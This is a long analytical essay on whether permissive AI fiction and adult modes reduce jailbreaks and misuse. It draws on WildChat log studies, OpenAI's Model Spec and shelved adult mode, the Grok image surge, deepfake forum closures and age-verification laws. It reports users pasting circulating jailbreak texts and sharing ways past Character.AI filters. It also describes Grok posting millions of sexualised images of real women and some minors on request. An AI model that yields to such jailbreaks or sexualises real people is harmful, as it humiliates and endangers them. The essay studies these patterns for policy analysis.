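Researchers can use chat logs to count attempts, or at least messages. The largest public collection began when researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the first release of just over a million conversations, from April 2023 to the end of April 2024.

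In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) had a language model read the first three exchanges of 573,453 English conversations and decide whether the user was asking for fiction. They defined fiction broadly enough to include roleplay, scripts and "what if" questions about existing characters. They compared the model's decisions with their own on 300 conversations. When it labelled a conversation as fiction, it was right 97 per cent of the time, and it found 94 per cent of the fiction. But it missed about three in ten sexually explicit requests.

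The "toxic" label came with the collection and applies to any conversation in which either of two automatic filters flagged a message from the user or the chatbot. The last column here is Gupta and colleagues' counts for fiction divided by their counts for all conversations.

| Conversations | All | Fiction | Fiction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 573,453 | 195,271 | 34% |
| Sexually explicit | 57,724 | 52,231 | 90% |
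| Flagged as toxic | 94,870 | 67,744 | 71% |

The filters flagged about 35 per cent of the fiction and 7 per cent of everything else. If a company had counted every flagged conversation as misuse, fiction would have made up about 70 per cent of the total.

A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.56 million English prompts of at least 20 words from a later, larger release of the same collection. It counted only requests for stories, leaving out other roleplay. Its percentages imply that stories made up about 55 per cent of explicit prompts and only 22 per cent of flagged ones. Part of the gap between 22 per cent and the broader definition's 71 per cent may come from counting individual prompts instead of conversations, or from the additional users. The broader definition fits the outlet argument better,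 since an outlet would cover roleplay, but the estimate depends heavily on which definition is used.

A few people also produced most of the fiction. Two per cent of the fiction users, at most about 200 of the 10,082 users Gupta and colleagues counted, accounted for more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations. One of them started almost the same story thousands of times over several months. Among the ten most prolific, 85 per cent of opening prompts repeated or nearly repeated earlier ones. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the total fell from 34 to 7.1 per cent.

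Both percentages are correct, but a company should use the first to estimate how many messages its reviewers could stop reading, and something like the second to estimate how many of its customers want fiction. The shares of explicit and flagged conversations could change just as much if each user were counted once. An outlet might therefore remove much of the traffic by satisfying a couple of hundred people, while nearly everyone else carried on as before.

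### From explicit stories to jailbreaks

A count of explicit stories would greatly overstate the number of jailbreak attempts, because users can request explicit fiction without trying a jailbreak. In the logs that Deshmukh and colleagues studied, the models refused about 23 per cent of explicit story prompts and 1.9 per cent of the rest, so most users got some kind of answer. The team also classified nearly 166,000 changes that users made when revising their story prompts, and only about 7 per cent of those changes were to a prompt that contained a jailbreak.

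Zhao and colleagues found that many users had pasted in jailbreak texts that were circulating on social media. The seven most common texts appeared 9,845 times in total. Three of them have names that refer to erotica or adult content, and those three account for 6,470 uses, or 66 per cent. This is the closest thing to a direct estimate of how many jailbreak attempts an outlet could prevent.

The share is lower if one counts people. The three erotic texts had 593 of the 1,297 users (46 per cent), counting people once for each text they used. People who used the most popular erotic text did so about 18 times each, compared with about four times for the most widespread general-purpose text. Again, a fairly small group of frequent users produced much of the total.

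A jailbreak's name doesn't prove what someone used it for. People can also use general-purpose jailbreaks to get erotica, so two-thirds may be too low. It may also be too high, because the count leaves out jailbreaks that users wrote themselves, and people who wanted something other than sex may have written more of those. The names also don't show whether the characters were invented adults. The most prolific fiction user kept restarting stories about high-school students, and an outlet for adult characters would not cover any sexual scenes among them.

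Sexual content is far more common in these logs than the violent content that novelists complain is refused. One filter, made by OpenAI, flagged 6 per cent of users' messages in the first WildChat release, and 88.5 per cent of those were sexual. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) studied 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a website where people tried out and compared chatbots. The same filter flagged 3.65 per cent of users' messages there, about seven in ten of them for sexual content (2.58 per cent of all messages). Allowing gore but still refusing sexual content would help novelists write scenes such as an amputation, but it probably wouldn't reduce jailbreak attempts much.

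Zeng and colleagues also searched for phrases typical of jailbreaks. After allowing for false matches, they estimated that 0.35 per cent of users' messages contained a jailbreak, about a seventh of the share that the filter flagged as sexual. The search would miss unfamiliar jailbreaks, so the true figure is probably higher. The 6,403 matching messages included only 2,199 different texts.

### What filters catch and who is in the logs

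An automatic filter judges the words in a message, which can be a poor guide to what the user intends. A villain's threat in a story, for example, can easily look like a threat from the user. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that OpenAI's filter had marked as harassment or hate but that contained none of the phrases on their own list for detecting abuse of a chatbot. Only 8 per cent were abuse aimed at the chatbot, and most of the others asked for offensive material, such as racist jokes. Of the messages flagged by both the filter and the list, only 35 per cent were genuine abuse of the chatbot, and the rest were mostly erotica and roleplay full of swearing.

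Filters can also miss requests that matter more. OpenAI's filter covered sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. A polite request for a convincing phishing email, or for ways to find out where a former partner has moved, might not fall into any of these categories. Fiction accounts for 71 per cent of flagged conversations, but its share of all misuse would be smaller if the filter missed many such requests, and there is no good way to tell from these logs how many it missed.

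The two filters also often disagreed. The second, Detoxify, flagged 8.1 per cent of users' messages in WildChat, but both filters flagged only 3.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one filter had flagged and thought most were flagged correctly. This supports using two filters to find unpleasant text, but it does not show that the flagged messages were requests for help in hurting anybody.

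WildChat's users were not typical either. They found the service on a website for people who work with machine learning, and they didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who didn't want erotica linked to their own accounts. OpenAI's filter flagged 6 per cent of users' messages in WildChat but only 0.16 per cent in ShareGPT, another collection of chatbot conversations. That nearly fortyfold difference is a good reason not to apply either figure to ChatGPT as a whole.

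Zeng and colleagues found that audiences also differed between chatbots on the same website. Models with few restrictions drew hostile and explicit users from the start. The filter marked between 0.2 and 7 per cent of opening messages as harassment or hate, depending on the model. Once the model had replied, the range narrowed to between 0.3 and 2.3 per cent. A user's first message can't be a reaction to the model's replies, so most of the difference in opening messages must come from who chose each model or what they expected it to do.

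This gives some support to opponents who fear that a permissive service attracts misuse. But the messages were mainly requests for offensive text, which is very different from fraud or stalking. Some users may also have tailored their prompts to a model they knew was permissive, in which case they would have behaved differently elsewhere. The largest difference in rates is also unreliable, because the lowest rate is based on six messages.

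The evidence is also dated. About three-quarters of the conversations in the first WildChat release were with versions of GPT-3.5, which could help a hacker or a fraudster far less than a chatbot can in 2026. Jailbreaks for hacking and fraud are more useful now, so they may make up a larger share of attempts. Rules on fiction have also changed. OpenAI now recommends that a chatbot answer the request for a steamy train story with a tamer version, which may satisfy some users who would once have looked for a jailbreak.

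### What roleplay users complain about

People sometimes explain in forum posts what they were hoping for, which logs don't record. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,078 Reddit posts by users of chatbots, mainly Character.AI, where people design characters for others to talk to. It also examined the descriptions of 2,468 characters. Among the most popular characters, 63 per cent had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user, and 22 per cent had violent or abusive ones. These descriptions show what the designers wanted, which may differ from what happened in the chats.

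A small group of users complained that characters had turned sexual without encouragement. Some found it a nuisance. One, in the researchers' paraphrase, wanted "a bot that falls in love with me but not right away". Others were upset, particularly when it happened in roleplay about parents and children, and one warned other readers by posting a screenshot of a character describing sexual coercion.

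Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Users said the company's filters cut replies off halfway and blocked even cuddling or kissing, while letting through insults about people's gender or disabilities. Some asked the forum how to get past the filters, and those who had succeeded posted the results and received praise. The posts Kieserman and colleagues quote on this subject are about romance, sex and stories that had become dull. They fit the view that many jailbreakers just want the fiction, although someone planning a real crime would be unlikely to discuss it there.

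The two kinds of complaint suggest that an outlet should be opt-in, because relaxing the rules for everyone could satisfy the larger group and make things worse for the smaller one. An adults-only outlet would leave out some of the people who were complaining. Character.AI still admitted teenagers when these users were posting, and several posts about heavy use mention classes or homework. Teenagers who want sexual roleplay would still be refused and might keep trying to get around the refusals.

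Users of AI companions seem to discuss filters more than they used to. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) sorted 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI companions. Over time, the posts shifted from happy accounts of the relationships towards platform rules, technical faults and effects on the rest of people's lives. This could reflect stricter services, but people also tend to post when something has gone wrong, and a change in topics doesn't show how often people attempt jailbreaks.

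Some heavy users wish they could stop. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use. They identified three patterns, which were escapist roleplay, artificial companionship and endless questions, and found sexual content in multiple cases. Because they searched for posts about addiction, their study can't show how common addiction is. Compulsive use matters here because a few heavy users seem to write most of the fiction in the logs. An outlet would remove many of their jailbreak attempts, but it might also remove refusals that gave some of them a needed interruption.

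One user in the study by Kieserman and colleagues held the opposite view, saying that Character.AI had helped them move away from other addictions that caused actual harm. This is a claim of substitution, but the harm was apparently to the user, so it isn't evidence of whether someone who might stalk or defraud another person would settle for a story.

### What users do after a refusal

Researchers would have to follow the same people after a refusal, or after they got the fiction they wanted, to tell substitution from escalation. They would need to see whether people stopped, persisted, asked for something more extreme or made real-harm requests. None of these log studies does all of this. Deshmukh and colleagues come closest, because they linked prompts across conversations when they appeared to come from the same user. This was essential because 94 per cent of revised story prompts were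 in a different conversation from the version they revised.

In the chat logs, refusals appeared to make users more persistent in at least one way. Among prompts on sensitive subjects, 17 per cent of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8 per cent of those that followed an answer. People who repeated a prompt after an answer presumably wanted another version of the story. The other 83 per cent of prompts after a refusal included rewordings and new subjects. These percentages exclude people who gave up and sent no further prompt, and the share of users who stop after a refusal remains unknown.

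Most jailbreaks didn't follow a refusal in the same series of prompts. When a series contained a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt 83 per cent of the time. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the comparison website, where jailbreaks were concentrated in first messages, while insults and threats became more common as conversations went on. This weakens the idea that refusals immediately provoke jailbreaks, although users may have remembered refusals from an earlier day or another service. It also means that some people could keep using jailbreaks after a company had allowed what they wanted, because they would never have asked plainly and learned that it was allowed.

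The evidence on what happens when users do get their fiction is only suggestive, and it is easy to misread. Deshmukh and colleagues compared series of prompts by the same users and found that explicit series were 1.78 times as long as others. The ratio was still 1.54 when the models had refused nothing, so refusals alone don't explain the extra length. The share of series containing something explicit also rose with length, from 42 per cent of those with five to nine prompts to 76 per cent of those with 50 or more.

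That rise may not be escalation, because a series of 50 prompts has many more chances to include an explicit one than a series of five. Even a steady move towards more extreme stories would be habituation at most, not escalation. The study didn't measure real-harm requests, so it can't show whether fiction prevents them, causes them or has no effect.

Researchers could learn more from existing data. WildChat includes dates and hashed IP addresses, and it covers a sudden change in what users could get from the chatbot. After OpenAI updated its models on 27 June 2023, the share of chatbot replies that the filters flagged fell sharply. Zhao and colleagues reported this as a monthly rate for all users together. Researchers could instead follow users who wrote explicit stories in May and compare their July requests with those of users who had written other kinds of fiction. They would have to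 read the messages to find requests for help with real harm, since the filters miss too many. They would also lose track of anyone whose IP address changed, and they couldn't distinguish users who had taken their requests to another chatbot from those who had lost interest.

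## What happened when AI services allowed more

A service that loosened its rules would test the outlet argument more directly than the WildChat logs, which could show what users did after OpenAI's models became stricter. OpenAI relaxed its written rules on fiction in 2025 and announced an erotic mode for adults, which it later shelved. xAI was far more permissive with images, and outsiders could count them because its chatbot posted them publicly.

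### How OpenAI loosened its written rules

In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told its models not to produce anything unsuitable for a professional setting. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, that could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. OpenAI adopted a narrower rule in February 2025. As quoted by a user in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, the rule still barred models from writing erotica, extreme gore or scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced "creative" with "artistic" in that exception.

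The forum user wondered whether ChatGPT could now write explicit material, but another user read the same sentence and thought it couldn't. The wording supports either reading, and the rule doesn't define what makes a story artistic enough. Any story is creative, so the exception could cover nearly all erotica, but OpenAI's tame version of the train story suggests a narrower reading.

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody can override the "root" rules, which mostly prohibit things such as contributing to a catastrophe or causing direct physical harm. The rule on erotica and gore is a "system" rule, one level lower. Users and outside developers can't override system rules either, but OpenAI can vary them between products or groups of users, and it mentions age as one reason to do so. OpenAI could therefore add an adult mode within the existing structure by relaxing the rule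 on explicit scenes for adults, without changing the ban on helping people make weapons.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains that the February 2025 Model Spec classes erotica and gore as "sensitive" content and information hazards as "restricted" content. An artistic purpose can justify a gory scene, but not a working recipe for a weapon. Hypothetical wording doesn't justify giving dangerous instructions either. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user begins "Suppose you obtain a tiny sample" of a pathogen and asks how to produce more, and the model refuses.

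OpenAI lets its models translate, paraphrase or correct sensitive text that a user pastes in, as long as they add no new forbidden material. Under this exception, the novelist could write her own amputation scene and ask ChatGPT to fix the grammar, but she couldn't ask it to add gore. OpenAI reasons that an edited copy adds very little risk because the user already has the original and many other tools could edit it. Much like DiResta's argument for a legal version of AI pornography, this reasoning depends on what the user could have done anyway, but OpenAI applies it only to text that already exists.

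Some writing can have the same effect in a story as outside one. For example, a fictional terrorist's recruitment pamphlet could recruit real people if someone printed it. OpenAI's models must not write material that praises or aids violent extremists. The company lists news reporting, history and education as example contexts for discussing such groups, but doesn't mention fiction.

OpenAI also recognises that people can lie about why they want something. In another example, a voter describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model offers only general arguments because, as OpenAI explains, a manipulator could pose as the voter to get tailored ones. People who expect criminals to pose as novelists are making the same argument.

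Changing the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, doesn't necessarily change what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI warns that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and a thread on its forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, is a complaint about that gap. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's models followed the rules significantly better than its best system from the previous May. It attributes most of the improvement to better training and some, possibly, to changes in the rules. OpenAI measured this with test prompts, which can show how models answer but not what users ask for.

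The February 2025 change could still serve as a natural experiment if OpenAI shared the right records. An analyst would first have to find out when ChatGPT began refusing fewer requests for adult fiction, since users can't respond to a policy change until it affects what ChatGPT will write. If that happened in April, for example, the analyst could compare how real-harm requests changed among people who had asked for such fiction in March and among similar people who had not. A drop in jailbreak attempts alone would largely reflect requests that no longer counted as jailbreaks.

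### OpenAI's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI planned to release the feature that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. According to Parameter, adult mode would have allowed explicit text but kept restrictions on explicit images, audio and video. This would have given users of one of the most widely used chatbots something close to a fictional outlet, at least for sex. Because it never launched, there is no data on how people would have used it.

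The objections came from employees, advisers and investors. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026) reports that one adviser warned of creating a "sexy suicide coach". The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes fears of unhealthy attachment and of suicides linked to chatbots. It adds that failures in age checks could have let millions of minors see explicit content. Even a fairly good check could let that many through on a service of ChatGPT's size. If 20 million minors used it (an invented figure) and the check mistook one in ten for an adult, two million would get in.

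OpenAI also had business reasons to stop. Tech Newsday describes the move as part of a shift towards core products as competition from Anthropic and Google intensified. The Next Web notes that in the same week the company shut down its video app Sora and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. This makes it hard to know how much the advisers' warnings influenced the decision.

The reported warnings were about users becoming attached to a chatbot and minors seeing sexual content, not about stalkers or fraudsters. Opponents of fictional outlets can cite them as a reason for caution, but not as evidence that permission attracts misuse.

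OpenAI wanted to finish its long-term research before making a product decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) mentions a lack of hard data on how intimate chats affect users and society. The research could help show whether permissive outlets reduce misuse if it also tracked what the same people asked for outside their explicit chats, but misuse isn't among its announced subjects.

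OpenAI had not set a launch date for adult mode by September 2026, though A Crítica noted that the company was working on systems to estimate users' ages. It was already using age detection to restrict teenagers. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that in August OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT without romantic language or implied feelings. Reliable age detection would remove one of the main objections to an adult mode, but not the fear that adults would become too attached.

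### Grok and the New Year surge

xAI took a more permissive approach. In August 2025 it gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" intended for adult content, according to TechSpot. By late December, users of X could also ask Grok to edit a photograph in a public reply. Someone could respond to a woman's picture by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result where she and everybody else could see it.

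On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

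The Times analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January. One AI model picked out images containing women, a second classified them as sexual or not, and people checked a selection. The Times estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the images from the nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the nonprofit counted 12,995 as sexualised and estimated from this that 3,002,712 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made were sexualised.

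AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, had already looked at the days around Musk's post. For its report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify 20,000 images and checked 100 of them by hand. He measured only how many showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and did not estimate a total.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
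|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | People in minimal attire |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million | None |

The two totals are compatible because the Center covered two more days and included men and children. With a random sample of that size, chance would shift the Center's total by only about 30,000 images either way. Its estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain because it comes from 101 images in the sample. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

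The Center counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing as sexualised, so Musk's bikini picture would have qualified. Its estimate of three million such images is not a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center didn't take prompts into account, so the total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures that Grok made from a written description alone. AFP, in a story on SpaceDaily, noted that the Center didn't say how many images lacked the consent of the people in them.

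Bouchaud's report shows that many of the images were nonetheless abusive. Only 6 per cent showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Nearly all mentions of Grok were replies, almost always under someone else's post, although many were questions unrelated to images. In several cases, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and Grok complied when other users then told it to sexualise her.

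A broad definition of "sexualised" doesn't explain the increase either. Even if all 311,762 images from before Musk's post had been sexualised, the 1.8 million sexualised images afterwards would be nearly six times as many.

### After X imposed limits

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image-making on the platform to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day that people without a subscription could still make images in the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. DW reported that X was also blocking such images in places where they were illegal.

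AI Forensics repeated its analysis for 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). The announcement of 14 January can't explain most of this fall, because it came on the second of the two days. The paywall may have driven away many of the people making these requests. Researchers and CNN also observed that Grok's account had begun to respond differently before the announcement (CP24, *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*, 2026). Interest may also have faded on its own, but such a large fall within two weeks suggests that X's limits caused much of it.

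The limits helped people less if their pictures were already online. On 15 January, X users could still see 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children that the Center had found, according to Engadget. Users also found that, under the new rule, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

AI Forensics and Wired found that Grok's website and app could produce much more explicit images than its account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that, in a mid-January analysis, an overwhelming majority of the content Grok's users had made showed nudity or sexual activity. In early February, a Reuters investigation, carried by LexisNexis, found that the flood of sexualised images on X had stopped but that the chatbot still made them on request, even after reporters warned that the people in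 them were vulnerable or would be humiliated. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, published by IBTimes UK, reported that Wired found such deepfakes on Grok's site in June and that xAI removed the ones it had identified.

This looks like displacement, but the figures aren't enough to establish that users moved from X to the app. AI Forensics' first report covered only Grok's account on X, so it has no earlier figure for the app or website, whose output may have been just as explicit in December. If people did move, the harm probably changed. Fewer strangers would see a picture made in private, but the woman in it might never learn that it existed and so couldn't ask anyone to remove it.

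### Whether Grok absorbed demand or created it

The Grok episode counts against a simple version of the claim, made by some people who favour permissive rules, that offering adult content absorbs demand that would otherwise lead to abuse. Spicy Mode had existed for more than four months when large numbers of users began undressing strangers in images, and it evidently hadn't satisfied all of them. The possibility that there would have been even more abuse without Spicy Mode can't be ruled out, because there was no comparison group of similar users who lacked it, but there is also no sign that this is true.

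Spicy Mode doesn't explain the timing of the surge either, since it dates from August. By the New Year, users could edit a stranger's photograph for free with one short reply, and the platform's owner had just joked about it. Conger and colleagues' figures can't separate the effect of the editing feature from that of the publicity.

A fourteenfold increase in image-making around a celebrity's post suggests that much of the demand for abusing people depended on how easy and visible the activity was. The idea of absorbing demand assumes instead that this demand is more or less fixed and will find some outlet. Some users may have switched from other tools, but probably not enough to account for the total. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a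 picture, but it is hard to believe that people had previously been making 1.8 million such images every nine days elsewhere.

The episode is much weaker evidence about fiction, since a fictional outlet would still refuse sexual pictures of real people. An edited photograph can humiliate someone as soon as Grok posts it, but a story about a stalker harms nobody else unless the reader acts on it, and most readers won't. Each image on X also advertised the feature to everyone who scrolled past, while normally only one person sees a text roleplay.

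Having an audience was probably part of the appeal for some of Grok's users. Private fiction provides neither an audience nor a real woman to humiliate, so it would have been a poor substitute for those users.

Grok's users seldom needed a jailbreak, since the chatbot usually complied with short, plain requests. The number of jailbreak attempts might therefore have looked normal during what Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, called "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls".

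## What happened when services cut access or added warnings

We can't tell from the available figures where users went after X restricted the images Grok could produce. Researchers have studied other closures more closely, including the shutdown of a deepfake forum and Pornhub's withdrawal from much of the United States. If outlets absorb demand, closing one should send users elsewhere, and it often does. But when people find the same material elsewhere, that isn't evidence that they would have accepted something different.

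### The closure of MrDeepfakes

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, a forum for fake sexual material depicting real people, shut down. Its operators said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service, though nobody has confirmed that the bill was the reason.

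Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted the posts made each week on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One is 4chan, an anonymous forum with an "Adult Requests" board where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. The other two are pornography sites that the researchers call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. Website A has a section for AI fakes, and users of Website B can tag their posts as "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities".

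To estimate how busy these sections would have been without the bill and the closure, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of unaffected groups, in this case sections of the same site devoted to other kinds of pornography. A computer chooses the weights so that the mix matches the affected section as closely as possible before the event. Suppose that 0.7 times the posts on one board plus 0.3 times the posts on another closely matches the number on the request board until April. If the two boards have 10,000 and 6,000 posts in a week in June, the mix predicts 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 6,000 = 8,800 posts on the request board. If the request board actually has 12,000, the estimated effect is 3,200 extra posts.

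A gap like this could be chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each unaffected section as if the event had hit that section, then checked whether the real gap stood out from the others.

On average, 4chan's request board had 3,294 more posts a week than its synthetic control after the bill passed, a large increase for a board that averaged about 10,300 posts a week over the whole study. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86 per cent asked for fake sexual images of real people, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The fakes section of Website A had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. On Website B, the "AI-generated" tag gained 103 posts a week.

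Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the bill and the closure mainly moved this activity elsewhere. Their figures fit that conclusion, but the two events may not have caused the whole increase. On Website A, posts began to exceed the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a 16 March British deadline for websites to assess their illegal content. On Website B, "AI-generated" posts dipped slightly until mid-June and only then rose sharply, which is late if the rise came from people who lost their forum in early May. The "Fakes" tag hardly changed, and "Celebrities" fell 65 posts a week below the expected level, though that could be chance.

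The 4chan result has its own problems. Only nine other boards were suitable for comparison, so the request board would have had a one in ten chance of showing the largest gap even if nothing had happened. A separate incident had taken the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote.

More generally, AI image and video tools kept improving during 2025. Better tools would increase posts in a section for AI fakes but not in one for, say, vintage pornography, so a synthetic control built from ordinary pornography sections would make that growth look like an effect of the bill.

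The size of the increase also suggests that some of the demand was new, rather than displaced from MrDeepfakes. An extra 3,294 posts a week for 23 weeks comes to about 76,000, while MrDeepfakes had only 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors in its seven years. The comparison is rough, because a 4chan post may be a single line of text, and people who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may have started making requests. Even so, displacement alone seems unlikely to explain so many posts.

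The request board was still busy the following winter. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected its threads for 41 days from late January 2026 and identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos. About 56 per cent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with less than 5 per cent in earlier studies. MrDeepfakes had allowed only celebrities as targets, but 4chan has no such rule, so anyone who moved there could now ask for pictures of a colleague. Cheaper and simpler tools, which now need only a single photograph, probably contributed to the change too.

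MrDeepfakes itself grew out of an earlier closure. In February 2018, Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, and many members moved to MrDeepfakes (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*).

These moves show that many people still wanted fake sexual images of real women after losing a place to get them, but not that fiction would have satisfied any of them. If 90 of a closed forum's 100 users turn up on another forum, anywhere from none to all 90 might have accepted a story about an invented woman instead. Displacement is therefore evidence about D, the number of harmful requests in the sum that weighs substitution against escalation, but not about *s*, the share of those requests that fiction would divert.

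If anything, the evidence about *s* is discouraging for this kind of abuse. Many users of Websites A and B posted fakes even though the sites have dozens of sections for other pornography, which was just as easy to reach. There might have been even more fakes without these alternatives, but the study had no comparable site that lacked them.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Laws that restrict ordinary pornography are a closer test, because they limit access to material that adults may lawfully use. Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages in January 2023. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version of the law 6–3 in June 2025. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with such laws in force by January 2026.

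Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in most of these states, including adults. Its two largest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws, so adults could keep watching by switching sites. They could also use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another state.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to measure how people responded to age-verification laws, comparing states that passed them with synthetic controls built from states that hadn't. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51 per cent, searches for the main site that didn't comply were up 48.1 per cent, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 per cent. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and got similar results from many other reasonable versions of the analysis.

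Google reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to each term's own peak, so a 48 per cent rise for one site may represent far fewer people than a 51 per cent fall for another. Subtracting these percentages from each other therefore doesn't show that almost everyone switched. Google also judges location by internet address, so searches made in Texas through a VPN server in California count as Californian.

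Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided both problems in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* They used browsing records from about 550,000 American adults who had agreed to let a research company track their devices. The company knew where its panel members lived, so a VPN didn't hide their state. For each state that Pornhub blocked, they compared the change in browsing with the change over the same weeks in states without a block.

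Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. People kept spending another 30 on the restricted sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs. They moved about 10 to sites that ignored the law and stopped spending the other 10 on adult sites. So of the 50 hours that the restrictions could have affected, people still spent roughly 40 on adult sites. This pattern held throughout the two months the study followed after each block.

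The panel missed private browsing windows, where many people presumably watch pornography. Desktop computers made up 87 per cent of its devices, although Pornhub gets about 92 per cent of its American visits from phones. The records also didn't show who was using a VPN, so VPN use had to be inferred from the time people still spent on Pornhub.

Measured in hours, people evaded the block about three times as much as they switched to alternatives, even though the alternatives were free. Chatbot users might likewise try a jailbreak before another service, but the comparison is limited because a VPN nearly always works and a jailbreak often doesn't. Evading the block could also have had a gateway effect, as it did in China, but Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift towards adult sites outside the top 25. This is mild evidence that evading this block didn't lead people to more obscure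 material.

The ten hours that disappeared matter most for the outlet argument, because if pornography keeps some men from committing sex crimes, as Kendall's American figures suggested, taking it away should have increased those crimes. Neither team looked at crime, and Brown and colleagues say they can't tell whether the reduction helped or harmed anyone. A cut of about a tenth in viewing time would probably have changed the number of offences too little to detect anyway. The laws therefore provide good evidence that people go to some trouble to keep a lawful outlet, but almost no evidence about what they do when they actually lose it.

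### Replika and Character.AI

Companion services have removed features much closer to a fictional outlet. In February 2023, Replika stopped its AI companions from engaging in erotic roleplay, and many users protested. In late March, it let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version.

That cut-off date could make a useful natural experiment. People who joined in the last days of January were probably much like those who joined in the first days of February, but only the January group got erotic roleplay back. Replika's records could show how many in each group left. Researchers would have to ask those who left whether they moved to another companion, went back to ordinary pornography or lost interest.

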